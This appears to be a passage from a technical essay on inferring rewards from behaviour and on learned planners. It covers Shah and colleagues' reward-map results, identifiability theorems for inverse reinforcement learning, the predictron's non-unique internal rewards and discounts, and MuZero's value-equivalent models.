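Shah and colleagues scored each method in two ways. They gave the inferred map to an exact planner and measured how much true reward it earned, as a percentage of the maximum. They also counted how many of the demonstrator's actions the network and map predicted together, on grids with the same rewards but new walls. The results stand in separate tables of their appendix. Here they are side by side:

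| Method | Actions predicted (optimal demonstrator) | Reward earned (optimal demonstrator) | Reward earned (average of all 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network imitates an optimal agent, then stays frozen | 61.3% | 87.3% | 67.0% |
| Network imitates a noisy agent, then stays frozen | 59.8% | 73.9% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | 62.0% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (joint training after initialisation) | 63.6% | 88.5% | 86.4% |
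| Same, but training weights and maps in turn | 62.8% | 86.2% | 85.0% |
| Joint training without initialisation | 72.4% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Training in turn without initialisation | 63.0% | −4.2% | −3.9% |
| Exact planner with built-in softmax | 25.7% | 98.1% | 71.9% |

Joint training without initialisation predicted actions best for all 12 demonstrators, but its reward maps were almost worthless. For the optimal demonstrator, the method with the best reward map predicted the fewest actions correctly. Several actions are often equally good, which limits predictive accuracy but doesn't explain why the methods rank so differently on the two scores. Predictive accuracy is the only score available when the true reward is unknown, and choosing among these methods by it would have meant picking a reward map that scored 2.6%.

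In the main text, Shah and colleagues give 86.2% as Algorithm 2's result for the optimal demonstrator, but their appendix lists that figure under training in turn and gives 88.5% for joint training. Either they quoted the wrong column in the main text or the column labels are swapped. They also report in the main text that joint training did better than training in turn, which agrees with the labels as printed. The main result holds either way. Both kinds of training earned about 85% on average with initialisation and roughly nothing without it, although the uninitialised versions predicted actions about as well as the initialised ones or better.

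It is also odd that joint training without initialisation scored exactly 2.6 ± 3.7 for all 12 demonstrators. If the maps reflected the demonstrators' behaviour, an optimal planner and a noisy, myopic one would be unlikely to produce the same score, so the maps most likely contained no information about the demonstrators. If the network had learned to ignore its reward input, the gradients for the maps would have vanished and each map would have kept its initial values, which could be the same for every demonstrator if the runs shared seeds.

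This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 72.4%, because a network with information only about walls shouldn't predict so many moves towards rewards. Perhaps the scoring program read the starting maps instead of the trained ones, in which case the 2.6% isn't evidence about joint training. The results from training in turn are safer evidence. Although the scores vary between demonstrators, from −0.8% to −8.7%, this method still combined ordinary predictions with useless maps.

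Scores this close to zero also don't look like reward minimisation. A reversed map would send the exact planner to the worst cell and earn a strongly negative score. If half of the ten runs had ended up reversed, say at −86% with the others at 86%, the average would be near zero but its standard error would be about 29 points. The reported errors for the uninitialised methods are all below 5. A map of random numbers fits the scores better, because it sends the planner to an arbitrary cell, and at most 7 of the 98 or more free cells have any reward. The reward minimiser is still a gap in the theory, but these runs seem to have failed in a way closer to the constant planner, which ignores its reward.

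Shah and colleagues remark that an agent can do nearly as well as possible by going to the best cell and staying there. A map therefore only has to peak in the right place to score well, and a map of optimal values does that. Even a good score, such as 88.5%, shows only that the method found the best cell, not that the other numbers are rewards. The difference would matter to someone editing the map, because setting the best cell to 0 sends the agent to the second-best reward on a true reward map but to a neighbouring cell on a map of values.

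Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the biases helps, but that replacing an exact planner with a network loses more than this gains. The results in the appendix support this for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner averaged 95.8% and Algorithm 2 averaged 87.0%. For the six noisy ones, the exact planner fell to 48.1% while Algorithm 2 stayed at 85.8%. The exact planner's built-in assumptions were probably wrong for several of the noisy demonstrators, so the comparison reflects the loss from a wrong model as much as the loss from using a network. All of the demonstrators were simulated, and the assumption that one planner serves every task would be much more doubtful for people.

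### What behaviour determines when the planner is known

Classical inverse reinforcement learning avoids most of these problems by fixing the planner in advance. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains unknown when the transitions $T$ and the discount $\gamma$ are given and the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Such a demonstrator chooses by softmax, with a known number $\lambda$ setting the amount of noise. For any observed policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ on the states, exactly one reward produces that policy with $v$ as its value function:

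$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s).$$

The formula follows from the softmax, which makes $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equal to $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Writing out $Q$ and rearranging gives $f$. Every choice of $v$ is consistent because substituting $Q = \lambda\log\pi + v$ into the soft value of a state, $\lambda\log\sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$, gives $v(s)$ again, since the probabilities sum to 1. With $n$ states, the reward therefore has $n$ free numbers, one potential per state. Magnac and Thesmar proved a similar result for econometric models in 2002, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended identifiability results of this kind from finite to general state and action spaces in 2026.

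Suppose someone walks through the two-room building as a softmax planner with $\lambda = 1$ and a discount of 0.5. The exit has a value of 0, and three choices of $v$ for the rooms give these rewards:

| State and action | Probability | $v$ = 5.13 and 10 | $v$ = 5.13 and 2 | $v$ = 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, leave | 12% | 3 | 3 | −2.13 |
| Room 1, advance | 88% | 0 | 4 | −0.13 |
| Room 2, leave | 0.01% | 1 | −7 | −9.00 |
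| Room 2, advance | 99.99% | 10 | 2 | 0.00 |

The first two reward columns are the original and shaped tables from the beginning. The last column is the logarithm of the policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) calls this a trivial estimator because it always fits perfectly. With this reward, every state has a value of 0 whatever the transitions are, so a new planner reproduces the old policy in any building. If the passage from room 1 now leads outside and yields no reward, the planner still takes it 88% of the time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that inverse reinforcement learning restricted to such log-policy rewards is equivalent to copying the behaviour directly.

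A second discount can settle the matter. In room 1, the log-odds of advancing over leaving equal the difference between the two rewards plus $\gamma\,v(2)$, where $v(2)$ is the value of room 2. At a discount of 0.5 the log-odds are 2, and at 0.9 they are 6. Both actions in room 2 end the episode, so $v(2)$ is the same in both cases:

$$v(2) = \frac{6-2}{0.9-0.5} = 10.$$

That rules out the shaped table and the log-policy. Room 2's rewards must be 1 and 10, and the reward for leaving room 1 must be 3 higher than the reward for advancing. Only a constant can still be added to both of room 1's rewards, because no action leads back into room 1.

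Cao and colleagues proved more generally that behaviour under two discounts, or two sets of transitions, determines the whole reward up to one constant if the two differ enough in their effect on future values. They also warn that the answer can be unstable. With discounts of 0.50 and 0.51, an error of 0.1 in the measured log-odds would shift $v(2)$ by 10.

Econometricians usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming that one action's reward is known in every state, which requires no second environment. Kang calls this a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can express, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right. If an analyst assumes that leaving either room pays 0, the fitted rewards for advancing are −2.5 in room 1 and 9 in room 2, and they reproduce the behaviour exactly. But once the passage leads outside, these rewards give odds of 12 to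 1 that the person leaves by the side door, when the true odds are 20 to 1. Rawat and Rust add that some predictions about changed environments are correct even when the reward is only partly known.

Rewards that depend only on the state are easier still to recover, and the rewards in the 14 × 14 grids were of this kind. Suppose a softmax planner with $\lambda = 1$ and a known discount moved around such a grid. The cell's own reward drops out of any comparison between two actions there, so

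$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(\text{stay}\mid s)} = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a] - V(s)\big), \qquad r(s) = (1-\gamma)V(s) + \log\pi(\text{stay}\mid s).$$

The left equation gives the differences in value between neighbouring cells, and the right one turns values into rewards. According to Kang, this works when only a constant potential changes the rewards of all actions in a state by the same amount. On a connected grid where the agent can stay put, any potential that does this must have the same average value at each move's destination as at the current cell. All neighbours of its highest cell must then be equally high, and so must their neighbours, which makes the potential constant everywhere. A known planner would therefore have left only one constant undetermined in these grids. The uninitialised runs lost nearly everything else because they had to learn the planner too.

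None of the theorems about known planners holds unchanged when the planner must be learned too. In the two-room building, a person who maximises $r$ and one who minimises $-r$ both have log-odds of 2 and 6 at the two discounts, so observing both discounts cannot distinguish them. If the discounts are unknown, the equation for $v(2)$ has no definite solution either. Rawat and Rust show the general problem by counting free numbers. A policy on a 14 × 14 grid with five actions has 784, while rewards for every state and action have 980 and unrestricted beliefs about transitions have 191,100. Economists usually remove the beliefs from the problem by assuming that people know the true transition probabilities, but an overconfident demonstrator violates this assumption.

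Sometimes the reward is the known component. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could then infer from the directions of their serves how the players thought each direction affected their chances. Algorithm 1 also starts by learning the planner where the reward is known.

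The other starting point is to assume that the demonstrator is nearly optimal, and recent theory has made this assumption more precise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with several imperfect demonstrators. It finds the rewards compatible with each demonstrator and keeps those compatible with all of them. The paper guarantees that this method recovers the rewards that would make an ideal demonstrator's policy optimal if either the demonstrators visit states and actions about as often as the ideal one would, or their behaviour covers enough of the environment.

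## The predictron: rewards and discounts with no counterpart in the environment

In the grids that Shah and colleagues used, the reward map has one number per cell, so a reader can compare it with the true rewards. The predictron's rewards can't be compared this way because its internal states need not stand for places or moments. Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, call its model "fully abstract". They require only that the totals it computes match real outcomes, and training determines the states, rewards, discounts and step lengths that produce those totals. Value-equivalent models give the right values but may be wrong in other respects. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced the game-playing system MuZero, credits the predictron with the first such models for predicting values without actions.

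### From an input to a return

Like the reward chain, the predictron has rewards, transitions and values but no actions. It makes a prediction as follows:

1. The encoder turns the input, such as a picture of a maze, into an internal state $s^0$.
2. The core takes $s^0$ and outputs the next internal state $s^1$, a reward $r^1$ and a discount $\gamma^1$. It then does the same from $s^1$, and so on for $K$ steps. The experiments used up to 16.
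3. The value head gives each internal state $s^k$ a value $v^k$, an estimate of everything still to come.
4. An accumulator combines these numbers into returns.

The $k$-step return adds up $k$ internal rewards and finishes with a value:

$$g^k = r^1 + \gamma^1\big(r^2 + \gamma^2(\dots(r^k + \gamma^k v^k)\dots)\big).$$

The zero-step return $g^0$ is $v^0$, which an ordinary network without a model would output. The one-step return is $r^1 + \gamma^1 v^1$.

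The final prediction mixes all these returns. At each internal state the core also outputs a gate $\lambda^k$ between 0 and 1. A closed gate ($\lambda^k = 0$) stops the calculation at $g^k$, and an open one passes it on to deeper returns. The weight of $g^k$ in the mixture is

$$w^k = (1-\lambda^k)\,\lambda^0\lambda^1\cdots\lambda^{k-1},$$

and the last return takes whatever weight remains. With two steps and both gates half open, the three returns have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

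One predictron can make many predictions from the same input. Each prediction has its own rewards, discounts, values and gates, but all use the same sequence of internal states.

### What training compares with real outcomes

The target $g$ is an outcome from the real environment, usually the discounted return that followed the input. Silver and colleagues train the encoder, core and value head on the squared errors $(g - g^k)^2$. They either average these errors equally over all depths or weight each one by $w^k$, which they call usage weighting. A separate loss trains the gates to bring the mixed return closer to the target.

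No loss compares an internal reward, discount or state with anything measured. The value head is grounded only at the starting state, where its output is the zero-step return.

The predictron's training target doesn't determine how much real time an internal step covers. Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 per time step for ever, with a real discount of 0.9, so that every state is worth 10. If one internal step covers one time step, its reward is 1 and its discount is 0.9. If it covers three, its reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and its discount is 0.729. Both give a one-step return of 10, so they fit the target equally well.

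### Shifting rewards between steps

The internal numbers can also change in ways that correspond to no sensible reading of the environment. One family of changes is potential shaping, applied to internal states. Choose a potential $\Phi^k$ for each internal state, with $\Phi^0 = 0$, and set

$$r'^{\,k+1} = r^{k+1} + \gamma^{k+1}\Phi^{k+1} - \Phi^k, \qquad v'^{\,k} = v^k - \Phi^k.$$

As in the general proof, the potentials in consecutive rewards cancel. At the end of the return, the value head's $-\Phi^k$, discounted by $\gamma^k$, cancels the $+\gamma^k\Phi^k$ from the last reward. Only $-\Phi^0$ remains, and it is zero.

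In a value iteration network with few sweeps, an end term distinguishes shaped rewards from the original ones. In the predictron, the value head absorbs that term, so every return stays the same at every depth, whether or not it fits the target.

Skalse and colleagues call a potential $k$-initial if it takes the same value $k$ at every initial state, and the predictron needs the case $k = 0$. For ordinary reward functions with a fixed discount, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two rewards give returns that differ by a constant $k$ on all trajectories from a state if and only if potential shaping relates them, with a potential of $-k$ at that state. The returns are therefore identical if and only if the rewards are related by potential shaping with a potential of zero at the starting state.

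### Trading discounts against rewards

A predictron also learns its discounts, which allows another family of changes. Each change assigns a positive factor $c(s)$ to every internal state $s$, equal to 1 at the start. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, it multiplies the reward by $c(s)$ and replaces the discount $\gamma$ with $\gamma\,c(s)/c(s')$. It also multiplies each state's value by that state's factor.

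Writing $c^k$ for the factor at $s^k$, the product of the first $j$ discounts becomes

$$\gamma^1\frac{c^0}{c^1}\cdot\gamma^2\frac{c^1}{c^2}\cdots\gamma^j\frac{c^{j-1}}{c^j} = \frac{\gamma^1\gamma^2\cdots\gamma^j}{c^j},$$

because $c^0 = 1$ and the other factors cancel. The next reward, or the final value, is $c^j$ times larger than before, so its contribution to the return does not change.

Operations researchers have long used this transformation on purpose. Feinberg and Huang (2015), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, use a version of it to turn undiscounted decision problems into discounted ones with the same optimal actions. They trace it to Veinott, who credited Alan Hoffman. In its general form, the transformation rescales the product of discount and transition probability, so with random transitions it can change the probabilities as well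 as the discount. Suppose a state leads to A or B with equal probability and a discount of 0.9, and B alone has a factor of 2. The new discount is 0.675, and the probabilities of A and B become 2/3 and 1/3. The predictron experiments use a deterministic core, so the rescaling changes only the discount.

A predictron with two internal steps shows both families at work. The original has discounts of 0.9, rewards of 1 and values of 10.

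| | Original | Potentials 0, 10, 10 | Factors 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Rewards | 1, 1 | 10, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Values | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 20, 40 |
| Zero-step return | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One-step return | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | 1 + 0.45 × 20 = 10 |
| Two-step return | 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) = 10 | 10 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 10 | 1 + 0.45 × (2 + 0.45 × 40) = 10 |
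| Change in the two-step return if an editor sets the second reward to 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Change if an editor adds 1 to the second reward | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.45 |

The middle column looks like a single large payoff followed by nothing, and the right-hand column looks like a process that loses more than half its value at each step while its payoffs grow. Potentials of 0, 20 and 20 would make the second reward −1. As in the two-room building, editing these components is no more reliable than interpreting them.

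Counting the numbers gives the full extent of the freedom. Two internal steps involve two rewards, two discounts and three values, and the three returns impose only three conditions, which leaves four numbers free. If all discounts are positive, the returns all equal the target exactly when

$$v^0 = g \qquad\text{and}\qquad v^k = r^{k+1} + \gamma^{k+1}v^{k+1} \ \text{ at every step.}$$

A perfect fit therefore means that the internal rewards, discounts and values satisfy their own Bellman equation, with only the first value tied to the environment. Any discounts and later values are possible, and the equation then determines the rewards. Factors produce the chosen discounts and potentials produce the chosen values, so the two families together reach every exact solution for a given input. With 16 steps and 280 predictions, this leaves 8,960 free numbers per input. The predictron is less constrained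 than the reward chain, where training fixed the value of every state.

### What the architecture rules out

Not all of this freedom is available in a real predictron, because small networks have to compute the rewards, discounts and values. The discount network ends in a sigmoid, which keeps each discount between 0 and 1, so the factors can grow without limit from step to step but can shrink no faster than the original discounts. In the example, factors of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 raise both discounts to 1, with rewards of 1 and 0.9 and values of 10, 9 and 8.1. A smaller second factor would need a discount above 1. The sigmoid also excludes negative factors, so rescaling alone can't turn a positive reward into a negative one, though shaping can.

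Sharing the core between steps adds a further restriction, because the same weights then compute the reward and discount at every step. The potentials and factors can therefore depend only on the internal state, and at every state the encoder produces, the potential must be 0 and the factor must be 1. To output values of 10, 0 and 0, the value head must distinguish the starting state $s^0$ from the later states. If the core's first step led exactly to the encoding of the next real input, the value head would have to give that state its true value, because training compares its output there with a target.

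But no loss requires such a match, and the network can easily distinguish the steps. Its internal states have 32 channels, and if the encoder left one at zero and the core raised it, that channel would mark every later state as internal. Silver and colleagues also trained versions in which each step has its own core, so the rewards and discounts can differ from step to step without any marker.

Even if every internal state matched a real one, a change in the discounts could still offset a change in the rewards. With all three values fixed at 10, discounts of 0.5 and rewards of 5 also give returns of 10. The reward chain had the same problem when its internal discount differed from the true one.

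The loss on the zero-step return constrains the first value, $v^0$, only if that loss has nonzero weight. Under usage weighting, an open first gate gives this return a weight of zero, so $v^0$ can be anything. Without gates, usage weighting trains only the deepest return. Usage weighting improved the predictions here, even though it constrains the components less.

### Predicting paths, connections and pool shots

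Silver and colleagues tested the predictron on mazes and on simulated pool. In one maze task, a fixed policy took 60 steps, choosing each move based on the four neighbouring locations. The network had to predict which locations the policy would visit, and the targets did not record the order of the visits.

The trained predictron nevertheless assembled the path piece by piece, and one internal step often covered several real steps. The network predicts each location separately, with its own gates, so it can presumably use a shallow return for nearby locations and a deeper return for distant ones. This result is meaningful because it concerns how much each return contributes to the output, which neither family of changes affects. We can infer nothing from it about the individual internal rewards. The internal steps follow the path's order but not its timing, so even here one could not match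 the reward at internal step 3 to the policy's third move.

Another task used 20 × 20 mazes with walls at about 30% of locations. The network had to predict, for each of the 20 locations on the diagonal, whether an open path connected that location to the bottom right corner. A program could solve this by flooding the maze from that corner, and the researchers suspected that an internal model could learn something similar.

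In pool, the network saw five small video frames of a table with four balls and predicted 14 kinds of event for each ball:

- hitting another ball
- hitting the edge of the table
- entering each of the four quadrants
- being in each of the four quadrants
- falling into each of the four pockets

For each event, the predictron predicted the discounted number of future occurrences under discounts of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.98 and 1, for a total of 14 × 4 × 5 = 280 predictions. The researchers divided every target by its standard deviation, so even a literal internal reward for a pocketed ball would not be 1.

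"The Predictron: End-To-End Learning and Planning" compared eight versions of the network, switching three features on and off: learned rewards and discounts, gates, and usage weighting. The version with all three had the lowest errors on both the connection mazes and pool. Learning rewards and discounts gave much lower errors than fixing all rewards at 0 and all discounts at 1. The gates also helped, especially in pool.

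The gain from learned rewards does not show that they correspond to something real. In the two-step example, rewards of 0, discounts of 1 and values of 10, 10 and 10 also satisfy the equations. For any single input, then, a network without rewards can produce the same returns as one with them, if its value head outputs the right numbers. The full predictron's advantage must come from how easily it can compute and learn those returns across many inputs.

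A predictron with 1,275,752 parameters made smaller errors than a conventional deep network with 4,853,096, so extra parameters don't explain the advantage. Predictrons also beat conventional networks at every depth tried, from 2 to 16 model steps, with and without skip connections (shortcuts that carry a state past some of the layers).

Changing a network's internal numbers can affect its gradients, and therefore its learning, even when its output stays the same. A structure can thus make good predictions easier to reach without determining what its numbers mean. Suppose the true target in the two-step example is 11, so that all three returns are too low by 1. With equally weighted losses of half the squared error, a small increase in the first discount lowers the total loss at a rate of 20 in the original network. The rate is 0 in the shaped network, because the later rewards and values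 are all zero, and 40 in the rescaled one. The three networks therefore make different predictions after this training step, although their predictions were identical before it.

Silver and colleagues also tested whether the predictions were good enough to choose shots. For each position, they considered 128 angles and two speeds for the white ball, added up the predictions for pocketing the other balls, and simulated the shot with the highest total. Shots chosen using the predictron pocketed 27 balls in 50 episodes, compared with 10 for an equally deep convolutional network. The difference is large, though the sample is small. Since the procedure uses only the final predictions, any internal model that produces the same predictions would have led to the same shots.

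### Thinking depth

Some evidence does suggest that the predictron's internal quantities have partial meaning. For each prediction, the researchers measured a thinking depth, the effective number of internal steps behind it. In the indexing used here,

$$d^k = \lambda^k\big(1 + \gamma^{k+1}d^{k+1}\big), \qquad d^K = 0,$$

and the depth of the whole prediction is $d^0$. It is 0 if the network relies on its first value alone, and 16 if it gives equal weight to 16 rewards and the final value.

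In pool, different types of prediction used different depths, and for four of the types, depth correlated with the real discount. This makes sense because a prediction with a real discount of 0 covers only the next moment, while one with a discount of 1 covers everything until the balls stop. Performance fell in every setting when all predictions had to share a single set of gates, so the network benefits from setting the depth for each prediction individually.

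Rescaling can change the depth measure, because its formula contains the internal discounts. A network with 16 steps, all gates open and internal discounts of 0.9 has a depth of 8.1. If the rescaling factors decline by a tenth at each step, to about 0.19 at the end, the discounts approach 1 and the depth approaches 16, while every return stays the same. The rewards and values shrink only moderately, so this change is well within what a network could learn.

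The correlation between depth and the real discount still suggests that training tends to produce internal models in which longer horizons use more steps, even though the loss doesn't require them. Factors set at random for each prediction would have obscured this correlation. The tendency was found in these networks, and one would have to test for it again in a new task or architecture before relying on it.

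A depth based on the gates alone, $\sum_k k\,w^k$, would be a better measure, since neither family changes the gates. But if all the returns agree, the gates are also arbitrary, because mixing the returns differently doesn't change the result. The gates are informative only where some returns are more accurate than others.

### One core for many predictions

The 280 pool predictions share one core, which is another reason to expect some meaning in the internal states. A state that supports predictions about collisions, quadrants and pockets for four balls, over five horizons, has to retain much about where the balls are and how they move. A simple readout would very likely recover the positions from it, as Gupta and colleagues recovered free space from their robot's map.

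This constrains what the states contain much more than how they change. If the core copies its input, the internal state never changes. A value head that is correct at the start is then correct at every step, and a reward of $(1-\gamma)v$ makes all the returns agree. The original column of the example, with its rewards of 1 and values of 10, could describe such a network. As with extra tasks in the reward chain, adding predictions doesn't exclude this solution, because each one brings its own rewards and discounts.

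If the predictron's core did nothing useful, the encoder and value head would have to solve the whole task. The encoder has two convolutional layers and the value network has 32 hidden units, so they probably can't do this well in a maze that requires search. The varied depths in pool also indicate that later steps contribute to the output. The core therefore very likely does useful work in these tasks, but it does so because the other parts have limited capacity. A designer who enlarged the encoder might unknowingly remove the need for the core to contribute.

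### Training the returns to agree

Silver and colleagues also describe a way of training on inputs without known outcomes. A correct predictron gives the same expected return at every depth, so the program can adjust each return towards the mixed return $g^\lambda$ by reducing

$$\tfrac12\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(g^\lambda - g^k\big)^2,$$

with $g^\lambda$ held fixed. In the connection mazes, they followed each ordinary update with 0, 1 or 9 of these consistency updates on unlabelled mazes. More consistency updates led to lower errors for the same number of labelled mazes.

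Consistency updates partly constrain the internal rewards, discounts and values by pushing them towards satisfying the Bellman equation on mazes that have no labels. They also give every depth equal weight, so they tie the first value to the mixed return even where usage weighting would give that value no weight.

The consistency updates give no basis for choosing between equivalent models. All three columns of the two-step table have a consistency loss of zero, and in general neither shaping nor rescaling alters any term of the loss. The updates also do not fix the level of the predictions, since rewards and values that are zero everywhere, or twice their proper size, are perfectly consistent. Only labelled examples exclude these solutions, and on an unlabelled maze the network depends on generalising from those examples.

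Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, ran into this problem with agents that also learned from real rewards. They tried several extra losses that make a learned model and its values agree on imagined trajectories. One that adjusted both sides of the Bellman equation towards each other did badly on the puzzle game Sokoban and five Atari games. The researchers suspect that the model drifted towards trivially consistent solutions and fitted real data less well as a result. A version that held the target side fixed learned faster than the baseline in all but one of these games.

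Their experiments in small random environments show how an error can spread when several parts adjust to one another. They added noise to the initial reward component and compared the successful consistency update with Dyna, an older method that adjusts only the values to fit the model. As the noise grew, the consistency update lost effectiveness faster than Dyna did. Wrong rewards could distort only the values under Dyna, but under the consistency update they could also distort the transition model, which then distorted the values further.

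## MuZero: supervised rewards and values, unsupervised transitions

The predictron's internal rewards only had to add up to the right return. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, also learns to predict each reward separately. This removes most of the freedom the predictron had, but MuZero's internal states still aren't trained to represent anything in particular.

### Three functions and one loss

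MuZero has three parts, all neural networks, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* calls functions:

- The representation function $h$ is the encoder. It turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into an internal state $s^0$.
- The dynamics function $g$ takes an internal state and an action, and returns a reward $r^k$ and the next internal state $s^k$. It is both the reward component and the transition model.
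- The prediction function $f$ takes an internal state and returns a policy $p^k$ and a value $v^k$.

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of imagined action sequences that starts at $s^0$. Each simulation follows a path down the tree, favouring actions with a high estimated value, a high probability under the predicted policy and few earlier visits. It then adds one new state at the end of the path and scores the path by

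$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r^l + \gamma^l v^l.$$

The search averages these scores to estimate the value of each action. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari games, MuZero picks an action based on how often the search visited each one.

For training, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first observation and feeds the recorded actions to $g$ for $K = 5$ steps. The loss is

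$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $u$ is the observed reward, $\pi$ is the share of visits that the search gave each action, and $z$ is a target for the value. The last term penalises large weights. The loss grounds rewards, values and policies but not transitions, because no term compares $s^k$ with anything. The paper notes that this internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

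MuZero's value and policy targets depend partly on its own predictions. In Atari, the value target $z$ is the sum of ten observed rewards and the search's value estimate for everything after them. The discount of 0.997 gives that estimate a weight of 0.97, so the values match real rewards only after many rounds of training. The policy target comes entirely from the search.

Go, chess and shogi give no reward before the end of the game, so MuZero omits the reward loss for these games and uses the final result as the value target. Its value loss doesn't involve the predicted rewards, unlike the predictron's loss on returns. In board games, the weights of the reward output therefore receive no gradient except from the penalty on large weights, so the predicted rewards are meaningless.

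Two earlier planners are closer to MuZero than the predictron because, like MuZero, they choose actions. TreeQN represents a tree search as a neural network and trains it to approximate the optimal values. A value prediction network unrolls its model along the actions the agent took and does not predict a policy.

| Planner | Main training target |
|---|---|
| Value iteration network | The action chosen |
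| Predictron | The return at each depth |
| TreeQN | The values computed by the whole tree |
| Value prediction network | The cumulative reward along the actions taken |
| MuZero in Atari | Each reward, and the value and policy at each step |
| MuZero in board games | The value and policy at each step |

### What the extra targets rule out

In the two-step predictron example, shaping changed the rewards from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0 without affecting any return. MuZero's loss would penalise the shaped version because the environment's first reward is 1 and the network predicts 10. It would also penalise the rescaled version, and MuZero can't offset changed rewards by changing the discounts because it uses the environment's discount. The reward loss therefore rules out both kinds of change for action sequences that occur in the training data.

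The internal states remain free. Take any invertible function $T$ on them and change all three parts to match:

$$h' = T \circ h, \qquad g'(s,a) = \big(r,\,T(s_{\text{next}})\big)\ \text{ where } (r, s_{\text{next}}) = g(T^{-1}(s), a), \qquad f' = f \circ T^{-1}.$$

Every predicted reward, value and policy stays the same. The networks can't represent every $T$, but they can always represent some. For example, MuZero's internal state consists of 256 planes of numbers, which can be in any order as long as all three parts use the same order.

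The state can also omit anything that doesn't affect the predictions, or record things that don't matter. A theory called value equivalence concerns how much a model can get wrong in this way and still support good plans.

### Value equivalence

For a policy $\pi$, one step of policy evaluation turns a function $v$ on the states into

$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\big].$$

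A learned model has its own rewards and transitions, so it has its own version of this update, $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the model value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ if

$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v = \mathcal T_\pi v \qquad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal V.$$

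Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of models that qualify. Suppose an environment has three states and two actions. For each of the six state-action pairs, a model specifies a reward and two free probabilities (the third follows from them), for 18 numbers in total. For each action, let $\Pi$ contain a policy that always takes that action, so that every pair is tested separately.

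| Functions in $\mathcal V$ | What the new function fixes | Numbers still free |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 18 |
| A constant | The six rewards | 12 |
| Also (10, 5, 0) | The expected next value for each pair | 6 |
| Also (1, 0, 0) | The remaining probabilities | 0 |

A constant function has the same value wherever the action leads, so it tests only the reward. Grimm and colleagues prove that, when the rewards are known, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave at most $|S|\,(|S||A| - mk)$ dimensions of the transitions free, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With all policies and all functions, only the true model qualifies, and if the network cannot represent the true model, none does.

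This result assumes that the states are given, but MuZero learns its own. The paper leaves open which state representations are compatible with a value-equivalent model.

A planner also doesn't need correct updates for every possible function. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm et al., 2021) requires only that each policy in $\Pi$ has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, several models can meet this condition, and any policy that is optimal in one of them is also optimal in the environment. This guarantee still holds if $\Pi$ is the set of all deterministic policies, but it can fail if even one of them is left out.

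The remaining models can have wrong rewards. Suppose an action gives no reward and leads to state A, which gives a reward of 2 and leads to C. State B gives no reward and also leads to C. The agent has no choice in A or B, and the discount is 0.5. A model could instead predict that the action gives a reward of 1 and leads to B. A's value is 2 higher than B's, whatever happens after C, and one step of discounting halves that difference to 1, which is the extra reward the model predicts for the action. Every policy therefore has the same value in the model as in the environment.

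MuZero's reward loss would penalize this model for predicting a reward of 1 where the environment gives 0. The reward loss therefore determines when each reward arrives, which values alone do not determine.

Transitions can be wrong as well. Grimm and colleagues sampled a model of a four-room grid that gives every policy the right value. In the model, the agent often moves diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow.

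Value-aware model learning, which Farahmand and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies a similar idea to the loss. It trains a transition model to minimize the worst-case error in the value update over a family of possible value functions. A later version uses only the current value estimate, which is easier to compute but tests the model less thoroughly.

The 2021 paper proves that, under a smoothness assumption about value errors, a constant multiple of a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the squared value-equivalence error for the policy that gathered the data. A low loss therefore means accurate values for that one policy, but the guarantee of optimal planning requires accurate values for all deterministic policies. The earlier paper had suggested that MuZero covers many policies and functions, and that this might explain its strong performance. The researchers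 later added a loss based on stored past policies, which slightly improved the median score over 57 Atari games.

### One state for two outcomes

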